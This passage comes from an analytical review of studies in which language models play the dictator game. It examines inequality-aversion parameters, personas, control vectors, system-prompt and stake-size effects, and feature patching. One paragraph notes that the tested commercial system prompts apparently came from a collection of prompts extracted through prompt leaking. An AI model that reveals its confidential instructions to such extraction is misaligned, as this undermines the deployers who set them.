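Cook and colleagues describe the models' choices with a formula for inequality aversion, which they adapt from a 1999 model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. If the dictator gives a share *p*, the value of the outcome to the dictator is

*v*(*p*) = (1 − *p*) − *a* × max(1 − 2*p*, 0) − *b* × max(2*p* − 1, 0).

The first term is the share the dictator keeps. The second is a penalty for having more than the recipient, and the third is a penalty for having less. The numbers *a* and *b* are the weights on these penalties.

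Keeping everything (*p* = 0) is worth 1 − *a*, because the dictator has the whole pot but the inequality penalty is at its largest. An even split (*p* = 0.5) is worth 0.5, with no penalty, so it is better than keeping everything when *a* exceeds 0.5.

When *a* is above 0.5 and *b* isn't negative, an even split is better than every other split. If the dictator gives less than half, the formula simplifies to (1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1) × *p*, which rises steadily with *p*. Giving more than half reduces both the dictator's own share and the value of the outcome. A dictator with *a* = 0.6 therefore gives exactly half, as does one with *a* = 60.

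This makes a model that always splits evenly hard to characterise. If the formula applies at all, the model's answers imply that *a* is above 0.5, but not how far above, and they give almost no information about *b*. The same problem arises with Gemma 3, which always gave zero. This implies only that its *a* is below 0.5, and Cook and colleagues could not estimate its parameters.

The formula also matches the one in the account of human giving in which people feel psychological discomfort when they fall short of a norm. That discomfort was *k* × (0.5 − *p*), and setting *k* = 2*a* makes the two expressions equal for any gift up to one half. A dislike of inequality and an inclination to follow a sharing rule therefore predict the same behaviour in this game.

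#### What the estimates can support

For the other nine models, Cook and colleagues use the variation in the answers to estimate *a* and *b*. They assume each choice includes random noise of size *λ*, so the probability of giving *p* is proportional to exp(*v*(*p*)/*λ*). They report the results as logarithms, which must be converted before comparison with the threshold of 0.5. After conversion, *a* is 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick and between 1.5 and 3.7 for the other eight.

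The probabilities depend only on how steeply the value rises below one half, which is (2*a* − 1)/*λ*, and how steeply it falls above one half, which is (1 + 2*b*)/*λ*. The data can determine these two slopes, but not *a*, *b* and *λ* separately, however many answers to the same question are collected. For OLMo 2, the published estimates are *a* = 3.68, *b* = 1.10 and *λ* = 0.374. Setting *a* = 2.09, *b* = 0.30 and *λ* = 0.187 gives each possible offer the same probability as the published estimates do, apart from rounding.

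Cook and colleagues conclude that every model they could estimate except Maverick is more averse to inequality than people typically are. They compare the models with a meta-study of human experiments by Nunnari and Pozzi, from which they quote values equivalent to 0.42 for *α* and 0.49 for *β*. Cook and colleagues use *α* for the penalty on having more (*a* above) and *β* for the penalty on having less, while Fehr and Schmidt use the letters the other way round. Cook and colleagues don't mention switching the human values, so if Nunnari and Pozzi follow Fehr and Schmidt's original convention, *a* should be compared with 0.49 instead of 0.42.

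Despite both problems, a weaker form of the conclusion holds. Any model whose answers cluster at one half has an *a* above 0.5 under this formula, and both human figures are below 0.5, but the size of the difference is unknown. The human figures are also averages over people with a high *a*, who split evenly, and people with a low *a*, who keep everything.

### Disguises, personas and control vectors

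Cook and colleagues then tried to move the models away from their usual splits. One method was to disguise the game as a foreign-exchange trade. A trader holds a currency position and can offer it to a buyer at a discount *p*. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price. The payoffs are the same as in their dictator game, with the discount in place of the gift. Both Llama 4 models recommended no discount, and Gemma 3 continued to give nothing.

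Other disguises had less consistent effects. In one, the user has yen left over from a trip and can either exchange them at the full rate or sell them at a discount to someone who is moving to Japan. Phi 4 Reasoning recommended a discount of about 16 percent, but the ordinary Phi 4 recommended 53 percent, about as much as it gave in the undisguised game. OLMo 2's discount was about 39 percent without an explanation and 17 percent with one. Describing the buyer as the user's best friend instead of an acquaintance made no significant difference. When the disguise was a landlord considering a rent reduction, Gemma 3 became more generous, giving 12 or 13 percent.

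Cook and colleagues think, based on the reasoning that models wrote before answering, that disguises work partly by steering models away from the research literature on these games. That may be right, but a disguise also changes the social situation. We might expect two people dividing a windfall to share it, but nobody expects a currency trader to give an institutional buyer half the position for free. The disguised prompts also ask what a trader or a user *should* do, so the model is again giving advice. A model could respond to these differences even if it never recognised the original game.

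Personas had less effect. Cook and colleagues drew 60 fictional people from an Nvidia dataset and collected about 25,000 answers per model. The choice of persona explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's gifts, but at most 6 percent for each of the six other models compared. With a persona, Gemma 3 no longer always gave zero, though it often still gave less than other models. For the other models, the persona mostly changed how they explained their gifts. For example, Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant called Kathleen, offered 45 percent and cited her professional values as the reason.

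The last method, control vectors, acts on the model's internal calculations instead of the prompt. It works in three steps:

1. The researchers write pairs of prompts that differ in only a few words. One prompt might begin "You are a rationally optimizing agent" and the other "You are a fair and equitable agent".
2. They run both prompts through the model, record the numbers that represent the text at each stage of the calculation, and subtract one set from the other. The difference is the control vector.
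3. They add a multiple of this vector to the model's internal numbers while it answers a new prompt. A positive multiple pushes it towards "rationally optimizing" and a negative one towards "fair".

Cook and colleagues built the vectors from the foreign-exchange version and applied them to the ordinary dictator game. Large positive multiples tended to move offers towards zero, and negative ones moved them towards half. Even Gemma 3 moved towards half when the multiple was extreme. This transfer suggests that the vectors capture something broader than the wording of the trading problem. It doesn't show that an internal representation of fairness causes models to split evenly by default, since they may ordinarily arrive at an even split in some other way.

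### Fairness or the number one half

A model might give 5 dollars out of 10 because the outcome is equal, or because one half is a focal point, an answer that stands out when something has to be divided, even if there is no other reason to choose it. Both explanations predict the same answer in the standard game.

A researcher could separate these explanations by tripling whatever the dictator gives away. Out of 10 dollars, a model that equalizes outcomes should give 2.50, leaving both players with 7.50. A model that defaults to giving half would still give 5, leaving itself with 5 dollars and the recipient with 15. A model that maximizes the combined total would give everything.

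The same design would solve the problem of estimating *a*. If the recipient gets *r* dollars for each dollar given, giving a dollar narrows the gap between the players by 1 + *r* dollars. A dictator following Cook and colleagues' formula therefore equalises the outcomes if *a* exceeds 1/(1 + *r*). This threshold is 0.25 when gifts triple, 0.5 in the ordinary game, and 0.8 when the recipient gets only 25 cents per dollar. By varying *r* and seeing where a model stops equalising, a researcher could roughly estimate its *a*, even if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

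Some evidence counts against a pure focal-point explanation. One half is equally prominent whether a model plays Player A or advises Player A, yet Scout and both Mistral Small models no longer chose it in the adviser version. At the least, a stated objective can override the focal point. But one half's prominence could still decide the answer when the prompt states no objective, as in the Passau study.

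### Remembering the experiment

The dictator game appears in textbooks and thousands of papers, many of which are probably in the models' training data. A model that recognises the game might repeat what it has read instead of responding to the situation in the prompt. Cook and colleagues found references to game theory and behavioural economics in the models' explanations. They regard this knowledge as a confounder, which they did not try to remove fully.

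Recognising the game doesn't alone explain an even split, because the literature contains both the theory that a selfish player gives nothing and the evidence that many people give something. Gemma 3 cited the theory and gave zero, while Phi 4 cited human behaviour and gave about half. If both models were drawing on the literature, something else must have determined which part of it they used. One factor could be confusion with the ultimatum game, where people do typically offer close to half.

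Huang and colleagues provide another reason to doubt that models simply reproduce what they know about human players. They asked models both to play and to describe the whole distribution of human choices in words and numbers. Across the benchmark's nine game scenarios, which include the dictator game, GPT-5.6 Sol's average distance from the human distribution was 24.9 when it played and 6.5 when it described how people play. Claude Opus 5's averages were 26.7 and 8.9. Both models can describe fairly accurately how much people differ, but this knowledge has little influence on their choices as players.

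A disguised game that keeps the social situation intact would test recognition better than the foreign-exchange problem does. For example, two strangers find an unclaimed envelope of cash, and only one of them can open it and decide who gets what. The researcher would also ask the model, in a separate conversation, whether the story resembles a known experiment. If recognition drives the even split, models should split evenly less often in stories they don't recognise. If they split evenly just as often in those stories, recognition is probably not the main cause.

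### Learning what people approve of

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on human judgements about which answers are better. People may prefer answers that sound fair, so the model may learn to give them whether or not the situation calls for fairness. Cook and colleagues consider this likely, citing an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 described itself as more extroverted and emotionally stable when the context implied that someone was judging it.

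This explanation works only if people approve of even splits by a model. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) provides direct evidence that they do. In September 2025, the researchers showed a representative sample of 1,153 people in the United Kingdom all 11 ways of dividing 10 pounds in whole pounds. Half the participants read that a person had chosen the split, and the other half read that the person had delegated the choice to a language model.

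Participants rated each split on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They could earn a 50p bonus for matching the most common rating in their group, so they had a reason to report what they thought others considered appropriate instead of their own opinion. The researchers converted the ratings into numbers from −1 to 1.

The even split had the highest average rating whether a person or a model had made the choice. The data did not support the researchers' prediction that people would expect a larger gift from a model.

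Overall, participants judged the model more harshly than a person, giving it significantly lower ratings for eight of the 11 splits, those with gifts from 0 to 7 pounds. The gap was still 0.20 points for the even split and 0.21 for a gift of 4 pounds. Ratings did not differ reliably for gifts of 8 pounds or more. On average, the gap was larger for splits that favoured the dictator than for those that favoured the recipient.

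If developers train models on judgements like these, one would expect the models to split evenly and, when they don't, to give more than half. Most of the Passau models do this. The match suggests that such training may explain the even splits, but the participants rated a model acting for a human client, who stood to keep the money. In the Passau prompts, the model has no client and the money is nominally its own. People might judge that situation differently.

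Two of Cook and colleagues' results also fit poorly with the idea that models split evenly just to please people. Gemma 3 can explain and defend its choices in conversation, so it has presumably had training of this kind, yet it keeps everything. The two Mistral Small models gave less when the recipient was the user than when it was an anonymous Player B, whereas a model that had only learned to please the user should do the opposite. Models may have learned more generally which answers sound acceptable, but that is harder to test.

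The most direct test would compare a model before and after the additional training. Developers of open-weight models often release both versions. The earlier version only continues text, so the researcher would have to present the game as a passage to complete and read the probabilities of the possible amounts. If the earlier version already splits evenly, it must have learned to do so from ordinary text, but if only the later version does, the additional training is responsible. Neither Einwiller and colleagues nor Cook and colleagues made this comparison.

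### Money that a model cannot spend

A model has no use for 10 dollars, and nobody pays it anyway. Perhaps it gives half because giving costs it nothing.

Cook and colleagues' formula can express this idea if we multiply its first term, 1 − *p*, by a weight *w* that represents how much the dictator values money. The even split is then best once *a* exceeds *w*/2. This threshold is 0.5 when *w* = 1, as in the original formula, and 0.05 when *w* = 0.1. If money is worth nothing to the dictator, any dislike of having more produces an exactly even split.

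On this account, an even split by a model is much weaker evidence of fairness than an even split by a person who gives up real money. But worthless money can't fully explain the even splits. If *w*, *a* and *b* are all zero, every split has the same value, so something else must favour one half, whether a weak preference for equality, a focal number or a habit from training.

In *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025) asked 1,195 UK residents online to divide £1 with a stranger. They paid one group for certain, gave another a one-in-ten chance of payment, and told the third that the payment was hypothetical. The hypothetical answers clustered more tightly around the even split. The researchers had expected them to be more scattered, reasoning that people answer carelessly when nothing is at stake.

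The average gift did not differ significantly between the three groups. But in a second experiment, with 308 people and 5 pounds, participants who were certain to be paid real money gave less, while giving in the other two groups changed little. Brañas-Garza and colleagues think that 1 pound was too little for people to care about, so even those who were paid acted as if the money were imaginary.

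This makes some of the usual comparisons between models and people look unfair, because a paid volunteer gives up something by sharing and a model doesn't. Hypothetical human answers would be a better benchmark, and they are closer to what models do. The resemblance is only partial, though. In the 1-pound experiment, more than 60 percent of participants gave half and about 10 percent gave nothing, whereas the newest proprietary models appear to give the same answer nearly every time. Participants also had an even chance of being the recipient, which may have encouraged equal splits.

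Some participants in the hypothetical condition may also have expected real money. In a third experiment, with 299 people, Brañas-Garza and colleagues asked participants whether they expected to be paid. Only about 30 percent of those who had read the word "hypothetical" understood that no real payment was involved, and even fewer understood this when the situation was described as imaginary. Gifts were more closely related to what people believed about payment than to the instructions they had read. If so many people misunderstood the word, a comparison between people who know the money is real and people who know it is not might show a larger difference.

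A researcher can't make the payment real for a model, but can make the endowment useful within the task. Suppose a model has to answer a difficult question and has 10 web searches to divide with another model, which has its own question. The researcher tells the first model that it will need about eight searches. In a control condition, its question needs none. If the model keeps eight searches when it needs them and splits evenly when it doesn't, the even split in the ordinary game probably depends on the money being useless to the model.

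Cook and colleagues' adviser version is close to such a test, because its reminder about points gives Player A something to gain. With that prompt, Scout and both Mistral Small models recommended keeping almost everything. Mistral v0.3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 were given the same reminder and still recommended giving away about half, so a missing objective can't explain their even splits.

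## What the system prompt changes

Dictator-game experiments have used three kinds of system prompt, and the same change in the split means something different for each.

A deployer's general instructions cover how the model should behave in a product, such as what to call itself and what tone to take, but don't mention sharing. If they change the split, the company didn't ask for this side effect and probably doesn't know about it. In that case, an experiment run under one company's prompt may not predict what the same model does in another company's product.

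If a persona, such as a retired teacher, changes the split, we learn what the model associates with retired teachers and can compare that with what real ones do. If the persona changes nothing, it may still have worked, since retired teachers may give about as much as everyone else.

A direct instruction about generosity, such as "be selfish", tells the model to do what the experiment measures. A model that then keeps more is following instructions, and no change would be more surprising. Such an experiment can still show how far the split can move.

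### Eight system prompts in the Passau study

Einwiller and colleagues tested only general instructions, from an empty prompt to the long prompts of commercial chatbots, with these results:

| System prompt | Reported effect on the split |
|---|---|
| Empty or one line | Little change, with few exceptions (Mixtral) |
| DeepSeek's | DeepSeek, Gemini, Gpt and Llama give markedly more |
| Grok's | Gemini, Gpt and Llama give substantially more |
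| Claude's | No significant change |
| Gemini's | Appears only in the plots |

They give no averages for individual prompts, so it is unclear how many percentage points "markedly" stands for.

Llama's place in the table is doubtful, because the paper also lists it among the models whose splits did not change significantly. DeepSeek's is doubtful too. The DeepSeek prompt supposedly made the model markedly more generous, but another passage reports that it stayed close to an even split in every setting. Gemini and GPT are the only models whose shifts the paper does not contradict elsewhere. GPT is the clearer case of the two, because Gemini's splits also swung with small changes in the wording of the task.

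A model's answers can shift markedly while the median stays at an even split. If a model keeps half in 55 of 100 answers and 20 percent in the other 45, the median share it keeps is 0.50, but the mean is 0.365.

### What could have caused the shift

The long prompts came from a GitHub collection by the user LouisShark, who describes it as containing system prompts and "various prompt injection/leaking knowledge". This suggests that people obtained at least some of the prompts by getting chatbots to reveal them, so the files may differ from what the companies used. Any differences would matter for predicting how DeepSeek's own product would behave, but not for testing whether these texts change the split.

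A text that circulates online as the *DeepSeek-R1 System Prompt* gives a rough idea of the file used in the Passau study, though the two may not be identical. It introduces the model as DeepSeek-R1, made by a Chinese company, and gives it several instructions, none about sharing: to provide "helpful, harmless, and detailed responses", state its identity at the start, comply with Chinese law and acknowledge that it lacks real-time information.

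Einwiller and colleagues gave every prompt to every model. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, for example, presumably received a prompt that identified it as DeepSeek-R1. The DeepSeek prompt was longer than the default prompt, gave the model a different name and contained different instructions, so any of these changes could have caused the shift.

Length alone probably isn't the cause, because Claude's prompt was also one of the long ones and had little effect (unless it was much shorter than the other two). Claude's prompt presumably also gave seven of the eight models a false name, so a false name alone probably isn't the cause either.

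The pattern of shifts is also about what we would expect if the name made no difference. Six of the seven shifts in the table occurred in models that received another company's prompt, and 14 of the 16 pairings of these two prompts with the eight models were mismatched in this way.

The word "helpful" is also unlikely to be the cause, because two of the one-line prompts, "You are a helpful assistant." and "You are an assistant.", produced similar splits in most models.

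More specific instructions could still be causes. A model that starts by saying it is an AI assistant may then reason that it has no use for money and give most of it away. The request for detailed responses could also matter, because the model might write more before choosing a number. Einwiller and colleagues collected the answers as prose, so they could test the first idea by counting how often generous answers mention being an AI.

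### Separating length, name and content

A better experiment would vary the name and the instructions separately:

| | Names DeepSeek | Names the model's real maker |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's instructions | A | B |
| Filler of the same length | C | D |

Conditions A and B differ only in the name, and A and C differ only in the instructions, so comparing each pair isolates the effect of that difference. Comparing D with a one-line prompt that also names the real maker would show the effect of length. The filler could be rules for formatting dates and addresses, but no filler is completely free of content, so it would be wise to try several.

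If the instructions affect how much the model gives, the next step is to find which sentence causes the effect. The simplest method is to delete one sentence at a time, but this can miss the cause when two sentences are each enough to make the model generous, because removing only one changes nothing.

Deleting each sentence with a probability of one half, and drawing a new version of the prompt for every answer, largely avoids this problem, because each duplicate is then missing half the time. With 400 answers, any given sentence is present in about 200 and absent from about 200. If the retained share has a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the difference is

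0.2 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.02,

which is small enough to detect a shift of 5 or 6 percentage points, assuming that the answers are independent.

### Ma's personas

Ma tested personas on ten models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and nine open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3 families. Each model played 10,000 times. The prompt described the model as a person living in the United States, with randomly drawn characteristics including age, gender, education, income, occupation and one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types.

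Ma's game differs from the standard one. Both players start with the same amount, and the dictator receives an extra 10 to 100 dollars to share. In some trials, the dictator can also take money from the recipient. The recipient is a stranger, a stranger the dictator will meet later, or a friend.

For each model, Ma estimated how every characteristic affected the share of the extra sum that the model gave, then compared the direction with research on people. The table counts how many of the ten models matched:

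| Characteristic associated with more giving in people | Same direction | Opposite direction | No significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being older | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| More education | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Being a woman | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Being married | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Extraversion | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Intuition | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Feeling | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Perceiving | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The last four rows are less certain than the others, because Ma inferred the human direction from research that used a different personality scale.

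Ma emphasises how inconsistent the models are, and more than half of the 80 results show no significant effect. But of the 36 significant persona effects, 32 went in the same direction as in humans. Models therefore seem to have learned something about which people give more, even if it doesn't affect what many of them give.

GPT-4o showed no significant response to any of the eight characteristics in 9,561 usable trials. Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi-3 3.8B showed none either, but they had only 535 and 773 usable trials, so Ma could easily have missed an effect.

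The effects also seem small. In a second set of trials, the model predicted what a person with the given profile would choose. The scales of Ma's plots for these trials suggest that being a woman, or having one more level of education, changed the gift by at most about 5 percentage points, and a "feeling" personality by about 10. Making the recipient a friend changed it by up to about 40.

Most models usually gave either nothing or half, so an increase of 4 percentage points in the average gift could mean that 8 answers in 100 switched from nothing to half. Cook and colleagues also found that personas had a limited effect on most models.

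#### Problems with the comparison

Ma discarded answers in which the model miscalculated the players' final payments, and this may have distorted some estimates. Ma assigned personality types at random, so about half of the personas should have had a "feeling" type, but only 38 percent of Gemma 2 9B's usable answers came from such personas. Perhaps these personas gave money more often, and the model made more mistakes when it had to calculate the result of a gift. If so, the filter removed generous answers disproportionately, and the estimates for this model understate the effect of personality.

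Ma's experiment also had no condition without a persona, so it can show how personas differ from one another but not whether having a persona changes the split. Llama 3.1 8B gave only about 8 percent of the extra sum on average in Ma's game, compared with 46 percent in another study without a persona. The two games differ in too many ways to attribute this gap to the personas (for example, Ma's recipients already had money), but the gap is much larger than the differences between Ma's personas.

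### "Generous" and "selfish"

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* varies one word in the system prompt. The prompt describes Llama 3.1 8B as a "generous decision maker" in one condition and a "selfish decision maker" in another. A third condition leaves out the adjective.

| Adjective | Average gift | Mean retained share |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 49.1% | 0.51 |
| None | 46.4% | 0.54 |
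| Selfish | 22.1% | 0.78 |

The researchers call the two adjectives personas. I would class them as direct instructions about generosity, because they name the behaviour being studied and don't describe the character in any other way.

The word "selfish" reduced the average gift by 24 percentage points, but "generous" raised it by less than 3. The model seems to treat an even split as generous, and it already gives nearly that much by default.

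This makes the Passau result more puzzling. In that study, long prompts that apparently never mentioned generosity made some models more generous, even though most models started from an even split. The comparison is loose because the study used different models, including a larger and older Llama, but it suggests that the long prompts may do something other than make the model act like a generous person.

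### Finding the difference inside the model

The researchers then looked for the part of the model's calculation that differs between the two prompts. They did this in four steps:

1. Llama 3.1 8B processes text in 32 successive stages, called layers, each of which represents the text as a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded these numbers at the end of both prompts and subtracted the selfish version from the generous one.
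2. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that express such a list as a combination of a small number of "features" from a very large dictionary. Features often correspond to recognisable ideas. One feature in layer 23, for example, makes the model more likely to output "split" or "50", while one in layer 28 favours "zero".
3. They gave each feature a score, **δ** · **d**, where **δ** is the difference from the first step and **d** is the direction that the feature represents. A large positive score means that the generous prompt pushes the model's numbers in that direction.
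4. They repeated this with eight variations of the prompts, such as different endowments or the words "prosocial" and "egoistic". They kept only features that scored highly in all nine pairs and always with the same sign, then selected the top 2,048, or 0.024 percent of all features.

This selection shows which features accompany the two instructions, but not whether the features affect the gift. To find out, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the generous prompt but replaced the selected features' values with those from the selfish run. If the features influence the decision, the model should give less.

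The effect depended on which features the researchers replaced. They had classified some features as more active during reasoning tasks, such as school mathematics, or during quick judgements, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Replacing the 328 reasoning features reduced the average gift by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing the 327 quick-judgement features reduced it by 1.0 point, and replacing an equal-sized random set of unclassified features reduced it by 0.6 points.

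The two prompts differ by 27 points, so the reasoning features alone reproduce almost 40 percent of the gap. The reverse replacement, which put features from the generous run into the selfish one, increased giving.

The researchers also combined the reasoning and quick-judgement features into a vector and tested it using the system prompt without an adjective. Adding the vector to the model's activations moved the model towards an even split, and subtracting it moved the model towards giving nothing. Cook and colleagues' control vectors had a similar effect.

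The vector also changed the model's behavior in other games. In the trust game, an investor sends money to a second player, who receives triple the amount and may return some of it. The model normally invested 16.4 percent of its endowment. This rose to 43.2 percent when the researchers added the vector and fell to 2.8 percent when they subtracted it. Answers to three arithmetic puzzles hardly changed, so the vector doesn't simply make the model output larger or smaller numbers.

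#### What the intervention leaves open

These experiments are good evidence that the features can change how much the model gives. They are weaker evidence about why the model splits almost evenly by default, because the researchers found the features by comparing two explicit instructions, neither of which is in the default prompt. A more direct test would be to switch the features off under the default prompt and see whether the near-even split disappears.

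The researchers' labels for the features are also rough. They labeled a feature "self-interested" or "fairness" if any of the ten tokens it promoted most appeared on the keyword list for that label. Of the features that matched either list, 67.4 percent counted as self-interested. But the self-interested list includes "everything" and "all", which could just as well describe giving everything away.

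The same method could help explain the Passau results. A researcher could run the DeepSeek prompt through Llama 3.1 8B and measure these features. If the features move in the generous direction, the company's general instructions work much like an instruction to be generous. If the gift changes but the features don't, the prompt must work in some other way.

### Is an empty prompt neutral?

A researcher needs a baseline to tell whether a system prompt changed the split. An empty prompt seems the obvious choice because it contains no instructions, though it is unclear whether it shows the model's own behaviour.

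*PyGAAMAS* treats the dictator's default choice as the model's preference. There is a reasonable case for measuring that preference with an empty system prompt. An empty prompt is the same for every model and doesn't depend on a company's or a researcher's choice of words, so the model's behavior must come from its training, the task or the sampling. Models are also used this way in practice, because programmers who access a model directly can leave the system prompt empty.

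Others argue that a model without a system prompt still plays a role. *Investigating Emergent Goal-Like Behavior in Large Language Models using Experimental Economics* cites the argument that the default "helpful assistant" differs from the characters that other prompts produce. On this view, an empty prompt produces the assistant that the developers trained, which is one character among many. The prompt may also not be empty in practice, because the software that runs a model can insert a default when the programmer supplies none.

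Most people who use a chatbot through an app also never encounter an empty system prompt. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, describes a tutoring feature that OpenAI created with a system prompt forbidding the model to do the user's homework. An experiment with an empty prompt might be weak evidence of how that tutor would divide 10 dollars.

Prompts that researchers call neutral have a similar problem. In the generous-selfish experiment, the prompt without an adjective still describes the model as a "decision maker" with "another player". It favors neither generosity nor selfishness, but the word "player" may lead the model to associate the task with economics experiments.

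For most of the Passau models, this dispute makes little practical difference. The empty and one-line prompts produced similar splits, so a researcher could use any of these prompts as a baseline. Mixtral's splits did differ between them, and calling one split the model's "own" would be arbitrary without a further reason to prefer the prompt that produced it.

The choice of system prompt matters most when the prompts are long, and the right choice depends on what the researcher wants to know. To study what training has produced, a sensible baseline is an empty prompt, with a few one-line prompts as a check. To predict what users will see, the researcher should test the prompt that the product actually uses. Suppose a model keeps 50 percent with an empty prompt and 30 percent with a company's long prompt, and nine in ten conversations use the long prompt while the rest use none. The average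 share kept across all conversations is then 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.32, much closer to the result with the company's prompt than to the result with the empty one.

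## What the amount changes

Replacing "10 dollars" with "1,000 dollars" in a prompt changes both the number the model reads and the value of the endowment. Either could explain a change in the share the model keeps.

Neither the amount nor its unit should matter to a purely self-interested dictator, who keeps everything at any amount, or to one who follows the inequality-aversion formula that Cook and colleagues use. When the endowment is *S* dollars, each split is worth *S* × *v*(*p*) instead of *v*(*p*). Multiplying every split's value by the same number doesn't change which split is best, so a dictator who follows the formula and shares 10 dollars equally would also share a million equally.

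Real people may share evenly only when doing so means giving up little enough money. Suppose that keeping everything causes a dictator discomfort worth *K* dollars, whatever the endowment *S*, and that the discomfort falls steadily to zero as the gift approaches half. Keeping everything is worth *S* − *K* and an even split is worth *S*/2, so the even split is better when *S* is below 2*K*. A dictator with *K* = 20 would split $30 evenly but keep all of $50. If *K* varies from person to person, the average retained share rises gradually with the endowment as more people switch to keeping everything.

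A number-driven player responds to the digits. It might treat 2,000 differently from 20 because the two numbers appear in different kinds of text. The share it keeps could rise and fall without any pattern as the amount grows, and could change when "2,000" is written as "2,000.00".

### Larger stakes and human players

Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, combined 31 experiments with 3,233 participants. They expected people to give a smaller share of larger endowments because the same share costs more. Giving half costs 5 dollars when the endowment is 10 dollars and 500 dollars when it is 1,000. They expected a weaker effect in the ultimatum game because a proposer with more money at stake also loses more if the offer is rejected.

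Gifts in the dictator game were slightly lower when the stakes were higher, by 0.14 standard deviations. If gifts have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, for example, that is a drop of 3.5 points. The effect was bigger in experiments with a wider gap between the low and high stakes. In the ultimatum game, the difference was only 0.02 standard deviations.

Larney and colleagues excluded experiments with hypothetical stakes, so their figures may be the wrong comparison for models, which are never paid. Brañas-Garza and colleagues found that the larger endowment reduced giving only among people who were certain of payment. A model that splits evenly at every amount may therefore resemble a person who doesn't expect payment.

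One well-known experiment did find a large effect in the ultimatum game. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, used much larger stakes than earlier researchers. They worked in villages in Northeast India, where 20 rupees was about an hour and a half's wages and 20,000 rupees about 1,600 hours' wages. Polachek and colleagues give the mean offers:

| Stake (rupees) | Proposers | Mean offer (share) | Mean offer (rupees) |
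|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 201 | 0.242 | 4.84 |
| 200 | 124 | 0.174 | 34.80 |
| 2,000 | 109 | 0.144 | 288 |
| 20,000 | 24 | 0.121 | 2,420 |

Between the smallest and the largest stake, the share on offer halved, while the sum on offer grew 500 times.

A regression on the natural logarithm of the stake gives a coefficient of −0.020. For an increase from 20 to 20,000 rupees, it predicts a drop of 0.020 × ln(1,000) ≈ 0.14, or 14 percentage points, which is about 4.6 points for each tenfold increase. The actual drop was 12 points, more than half of it between 20 and 200 rupees. Only that step is clearly significant by itself, partly because only 24 proposers had 20,000 rupees to divide.

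These offers are all well below the usual 40 percent because the researchers worded the instructions to encourage low offers, so that they could see whether responders would reject them. Rejections became very rare as the stakes rose. Proposers who expected this could safely offer a smaller share, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that they cared less about fairness when more money was involved. This explanation doesn't apply to the dictator game, where recipients can't reject an offer.

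### Amounts in the Passau study

Einwiller and colleagues found that Gemini typically gave away a much larger share as the amount rose, whereas people give a smaller one. Grok was erratic, as was Mixtral to a lesser extent, while DeepSeek and Claude still typically split the amount evenly.

Unlike the players described above, a dictator who wants a limited sum and gives away the rest would behave like Gemini. Someone who always keeps 5 dollars has a retained share of 0.5 when the endowment is 10 dollars and 0.005 when it is 1,000. Testing this explanation would require looking at how many dollars Gemini keeps at each amount, not only at the share. Because Gemini is also sensitive to wording, the test would need to compare amounts under the same wording.

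The amounts with 10 and 20 decimal places can help separate the effect of a number's digits from the effect of its value. For practical purposes, 7.3819204756 dollars is worth the same as 7.38 dollars, so if a model splits the two differently, the extra digits must be the cause. Testing this requires both versions of the same amount. Einwiller and colleagues plot the results for the long decimals and the "special" numbers but do not discuss them separately.

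Long decimals barely affect the measured share. If a model rounds one half of the amount to the nearest cent and not the other, the retained share changes by about 0.0001. A bigger risk is that the model miswrites a long number and the software discards the answer.

### Ten models and five stakes

Polachek and colleagues ran the fullest test of the amount's effect. They had ten models divide 20, 200, 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 rupees in the dictator game and the ultimatum game. The four smaller amounts came from the Indian experiment. The researchers added 200,000 rupees partly because inflation and exchange rates had reduced the value of 20,000 rupees from about 410 US dollars to about 239.

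The prompt also gave the model's wealth before the experiment as either nothing or 493 rupees, the average that one group of the Indian participants had earned beforehand. With two games, five stakes, two levels of wealth and 150 queries per condition, each model received 3,000 queries.

Polachek and colleagues use a very different prompt from the short Passau task. They ask the model to respond as if it were human, promise payment in cash, and explain that the proposer earns most by making the lowest possible offer. The model must answer with only a number. A model that keeps everything may be following the advice, so its offers are not comparable with the Passau baseline. Comparisons between amounts are sounder because the advice is the same for each amount.

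The table shows the mean share kept in the dictator game. Each figure combines both levels of wealth. Most are based on about 300 answers, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's are based on fewer because it often failed to return a usable number. For 2,000 rupees, only 181 of its 300 answers counted.

| Model | 20 | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.937 | 0.793 | 0.804 | 0.873 | 0.840 |
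| GPT-4 | 0.510 | 0.517 | 0.503 | 0.524 | 0.507 |
| GPT-4o | 0.518 | 0.539 | 0.573 | 0.532 | 0.527 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.543 | 0.615 | 0.873 | 0.733 | 0.532 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.945 | 0.856 | 0.883 | 0.995 | 0.980 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.656 | 0.773 | 0.752 | 0.869 | 0.832 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 0.746 | 0.530 | 0.691 | 0.552 | 0.752 |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.955 | 0.899 | 0.986 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
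| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.650 | 0.500 |

Two of the paper's model names may be wrong. Its appendix lists the identifiers the researchers used to request each model. "GPT-5.1" is listed as gpt-5-2025-08-07 and "Opus 4.1" as claude-opus-4-5-20251101, which suggests that the models were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The tables here keep the paper's names.

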